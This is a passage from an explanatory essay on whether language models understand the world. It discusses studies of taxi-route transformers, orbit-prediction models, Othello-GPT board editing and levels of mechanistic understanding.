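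The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the third model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

The incoherence had practical effects in another test, where the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if a street were closed. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 74% of its routes when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns.

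A detour is a harsh test for a model trained only on shortest routes, because it puts the car somewhere such a route would never go. But the test with two cars is fair even to that model, since the shortest way onward doesn't depend on how the car arrived. The success of the random-walk model also suggests that the problem lay partly in the training data, since a model can learn a better map through prediction if the examples cover more of the city.

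Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why predicting the next step correctly proves little. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

They found similar inconsistency in language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle they gave it when the clues fully determined who sat where. But when two incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 gave consistent answers about which further clues were allowed only about 21% of the time.

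### Predicting orbits without gravity

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied the astronomers' problem. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a list of the planets' positions over time. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new systems.

The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. According to Newton, this force follows

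*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. If the model had learned to predict orbits by working out forces, it should have picked up the new task easily from a limited number of examples. To see what it had learned instead, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all.

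The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple method that had the true masses and positions. This comparison favors the simple method, because the transformer saw only positions, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. The five contradictory formulas are still good evidence that the transformer had no single law of gravity to apply.

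They also tried three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, and had to predict the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law appears in many texts, so the models had probably learned to state it, but they did not recognize that it applied here. Newer models may do better.

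*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the transformer's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbors. It learned this imperfectly, and its internal representation of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, with some random noise to make them more stable, and varied how many past positions the models could use. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of information, where 1 is perfect:

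| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

They conclude that a model with a long memory fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one with a short memory computes forces, as Newton did. This shows that transformers can learn something like Newton's account without having the law built in. But the evidence comes only from probes, so it doesn't establish that either model uses the information the probes find. The force result is also partly expected, because two positions give a planet's velocity, and to predict the next position a model then needs only the change in velocity, which the force determines.

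If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. A model that extends the ellipse through past positions would predict that the planet keeps orbiting, while a model that calculates forces could predict the escape if it knew the new mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the second kind of model would handle radically new cases.

The model with the longer memory also predicted ordinary orbits more accurately. So training a model to predict doesn't necessarily favor the causal explanation, even when the model could learn it. Language models can use very long stretches of earlier text, so their training may likewise favor continuing a pattern without learning what produces it.

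### Editing the board in Othello

The best evidence on the other side comes from Othello-GPT, the small model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves. In Othello, players place discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million random games. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

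To check whether the model had memorized games, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible first moves. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games. Yetman cites this result against treating such models as look-up tables, because many of the test sequences could not have been in the table.

Li and colleagues then edited the board inside the model. They used a probe to read the state of every square, chose one square, and adjusted the hidden states until the probe reported a different disc there. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the mistakes:

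| Edited board | Average mistakes without the edit | Average mistakes with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in any game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is especially impressive. No sequence of legal moves leads to these boards, so they can't have been in the training data, yet the model predicted almost exactly the right moves. This shows more than that an internal state causes the output, because the predictions were in effect correct for a case that had never happened.

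Later work strengthened the result. Li and colleagues had found that linear probes made mistakes on more than 20% of squares, and concluded that the model stored the board in a complicated form. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes can read the board in those terms, and simple edits to the model's activations along the probes' directions change the moves it predicts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game learned very similar features of the board.

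But Othello is far simpler than the world people write about. Yildirim and Paul point out that the game is small enough for millions of examples to cover it densely, and that every square has its own token. Ordinary text has no token for the amount of milk in Noor's pitcher or for what she can see from behind the counter.

### One world model or many local rules

Some researchers think that models succeed by combining many rules that each work in a limited set of cases, rather than by using a single coherent model of the world. Vafa and colleagues cite studies of Othello and arithmetic that found such "bags of heuristics" inside models, and their own experiments support a version of this view.

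Researchers took transformers that had learned Othello, gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, and trained the models to predict the labels from 100 examples. If a model represents move sequences as boards, it should give the same label to two sequences that produce the same board. The models scored about 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect, which was the same as without Othello training. They were also more likely to give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both. They seemed to group boards by which moves could come next, which is all that predicting legal moves requires.

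The same paper reports a more favorable result on a different test. When the researchers trained transformers to predict which player had more discs, those that had first learned Othello reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for those that hadn't. Counting discs requires information about the whole board, so the models had learned more about the board than which moves were legal. But they didn't automatically rely on that information when learning an arbitrary task from a few examples.

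Local rules and a representation of the board can also coexist. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the standard account, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The model could do both steps with local rules. For example, it might treat a move to E4 as legal if E4 is empty, D4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one's own. Since this is one of the rules of Othello, using it isn't a crude substitute for understanding them.

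Newton's law is also local, in the sense that it gives the force on a planet from where things are now, while Kepler's ellipse describes the whole orbit. So local rules are not a flaw in a model. The problem was that the orbit model applied different rules to different solar systems, and the taxi models' rules didn't fit together into a single map of the city.

The belief studies leave the same question open. Lookbacks explain how Llama finds the right drink in stories with two characters and two containers. But a model could use separate mechanisms for those stories, for transparent bags and for phone calls, with nothing to keep its answers consistent across them.

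### Understanding in degrees

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three levels of it that researchers can look for inside a model. They think it is a mistake to ask whether models understand as if the question had a single answer.

Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. One example is an internal feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When Anthropic's researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge. Understanding the state of the world means connecting facts and tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding means replacing many separate facts with a compact rule that explains them.

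Their evidence for the highest level includes grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as one would expect if a short general rule had replaced a long list of memorized answers.

Under this scheme, a hidden state for "red" could be part of conceptual understanding, and the lookbacks for Bob's beer are a modest case of tracking the state of the world, but neither is principled understanding. To show principled understanding, researchers would need to find something in a model that connects seeing, hearing and being told as different ways of forming a belief.

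Beckmann and Queloz also hold that these levels exist alongside memorized phrases and shallow shortcuts, and that a model may use any of them on a given task. This fits the evidence better than either extreme view of language models and explains why a model can pass one version of a story and fail another. But their lowest level requires little, and someone who shares Mitchell and Krakauer's view could accept all of their evidence and still not call it understanding. The two sides agree more than their dispute over the word "understanding" suggests, because Beckmann and Queloz also consider a grasp of causes and principles the most important kind of connection.

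### Would people pass the same tests?

A strict enough standard of understanding would exclude people as well. Kepler predicted orbits accurately without the law of gravity. He would have failed the test with forces, but it would be odd to say that he understood nothing about how planets move. Many people who can find their way around Manhattan could not say whether two unfamiliar lists of turns end at the same corner. People also failed half of the altered belief stories that Strachan and colleagues gave them.

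Yildirim and Paul accept that human world models are often coarse. A person needs only a rough mental simulation to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, and people planning a path through a maze keep only some of its walls in mind. Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models make a similar trade-off, learning as much about the world as their training tasks require.

Yetman allows for partial knowledge in a different way, holding that a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, and doing so helps produce robust behavior. The state doesn't have to be entirely accurate. A map of Toronto that gets everything wrong except the highways still works for a driver who stays on them.

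A system therefore shouldn't need a complete and consistent model of a city, or of the mind, to have a rudimentary understanding of it, but it is fair to expect the system to cope with small changes. The taxi model trained on shortest routes often couldn't get around a closed street, something most drivers can do.

### What better scores can't settle

Some of the critics' claims no longer describe current systems. Language models now give plausible answers to the kind of plea for help that was supposed to expose the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. In 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer listed intervening to test hypotheses among the abilities that AI systems lacked. Mechanist, the AI system that found belief heads in Pythia, tests hypotheses by removing parts of another model and measuring what changes. Yetman also cites work by Lampinen and colleagues in which language models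 inferred causal links they had not seen.

The critics Yildirim and Paul predicted that larger, better-trained models would match human color perception more closely. Results have been mixed. GPT-4's color ratings are close to people's, but in the newer models that Loyola and colleagues examined, the arrangement of the hidden states still matches CIELAB only weakly.

These improvements are evidence against the claim that models can't do certain things, but much weaker evidence about how models do them. Mechanist might design a successful experiment by reasoning about causes or by following the many published papers that describe similar experiments, and its success doesn't show which it did. The orbit model had no consistent law of gravity, but nobody could have told this from its almost perfect predictions.

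The objection about mechanism can go too far, however. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that for very large models, any test might contain subtle correlations that allow a high score without humanlike understanding. If that reply is always sufficient, no performance could count as evidence of understanding. They recognize this difficulty and ask whether it would make sense to call such correlations "spurious" if they gave a model abilities equivalent to ours. A model that answered correctly no matter how anyone changed the situation would have to contain the relevant causal information in some form, even one unlike anything in a human mind.

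No one can test every change, but knowing the mechanism helps predict how a model will behave in untested cases. The Othello experiments are persuasive because they combine evidence about mechanism and behavior. Researchers edited a specific internal state and correctly predicted the model's answers on boards that could never occur in a game. For belief attribution, most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from open models released in 2024 or earlier, while the strongest performance comes from newer commercial models.
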